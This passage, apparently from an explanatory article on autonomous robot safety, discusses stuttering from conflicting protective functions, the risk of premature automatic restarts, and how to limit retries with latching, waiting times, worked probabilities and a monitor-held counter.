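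A robot can also get stuck when two of its protective functions interfere with each other. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a driverless vehicle that had to make a sharp turn at a junction. Its safety system braked whenever the vehicle strayed too far from its planned path and came too close to an obstacle. Another function limited how quickly the vehicle could steer at low speed, to protect the steering. Braking therefore made it harder to follow the turn, so the vehicle strayed further and braked again, and it could stutter in the middle of the junction. Each function worked as designed, and an earlier analysis traced the problem to an unlucky choice of settings.

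The most serious risk is that a restart does harm. Negri lists restarting too soon among the unsafe actions of a warehouse robot, with an example in which the software's confidence level recovers and it sets the robot moving while a person is still 80 centimetres away. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had also resumed by itself. Negri's list also includes a stop that lasts too long because the software has misidentified an object, so making restarts more cautious to avoid the first error will cause more of the second.

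### Limits on retries

These problems are reasons to limit automatic returns rather than forbid them. A common solution is to let the robot try to resume a few times and then latch the stop. Electricity companies have long done something similar on overhead lines, where many faults are brief, such as a branch touching a wire. A switch reconnects the line automatically, but after a few failed attempts it locks open until a crew has checked the line.

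Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a robot's stops have a persistent cause and that no retry succeeds in these cases. The other 95% have a passing cause, and each retry succeeds 90% of the time. After *n* failed retries, the probability that the cause is persistent is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ)

| Retries before the latch | Stops that need a person | Share of these with a persistent cause |
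|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 1 | 14.5% | 34% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 84% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 98% |

Two retries save most of the trips, and a third adds little. Two retries also raise the share of stops with a real problem from one in 20 to five in six, so checking is clearly worth the operator's time. With no retries, an operator finds a problem so rarely that they may stop looking.

Automatic retries let a robot with a persistent fault move up to twice more before anyone examines it. That is acceptable if the monitor would detect the fault each time. If the brakes have failed or someone may be under the robot, even one retry could be too many.

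Waiting times help when the cause of a stop passes by itself. If a robot waits 5 seconds before the first retry, 10 before the second and 20 before the third, a slow pedestrian has 35 seconds to move on, and the robot can't switch rapidly between stopping and starting. The danger may remain after the wait, so the monitor still has to check its sensors before each retry.

The designer also has to decide what counts as a failed retry. The robot with the wrong map drives off every time, and the stuttering vehicle does too, briefly, so a counter that resets whenever the robot moves would never reach its limit. It is better to reset the counter only after real progress, such as 20 metres along the route or the next lamp measured. With a limit of two retries, the robot with the wrong map would then latch at its third takeover, less than half a minute after the first.

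The counter should be in the monitor, because a faulty main controller could otherwise keep clearing it. It should also keep its value when the robot loses power, or switching the robot off and on would reset the number of retries. Someone has to see the count even when the robot never reaches the limit. If the back-up takes control 20 times a day and returns it every time, the robot can appear to work normally, but its main controller may be getting worse.
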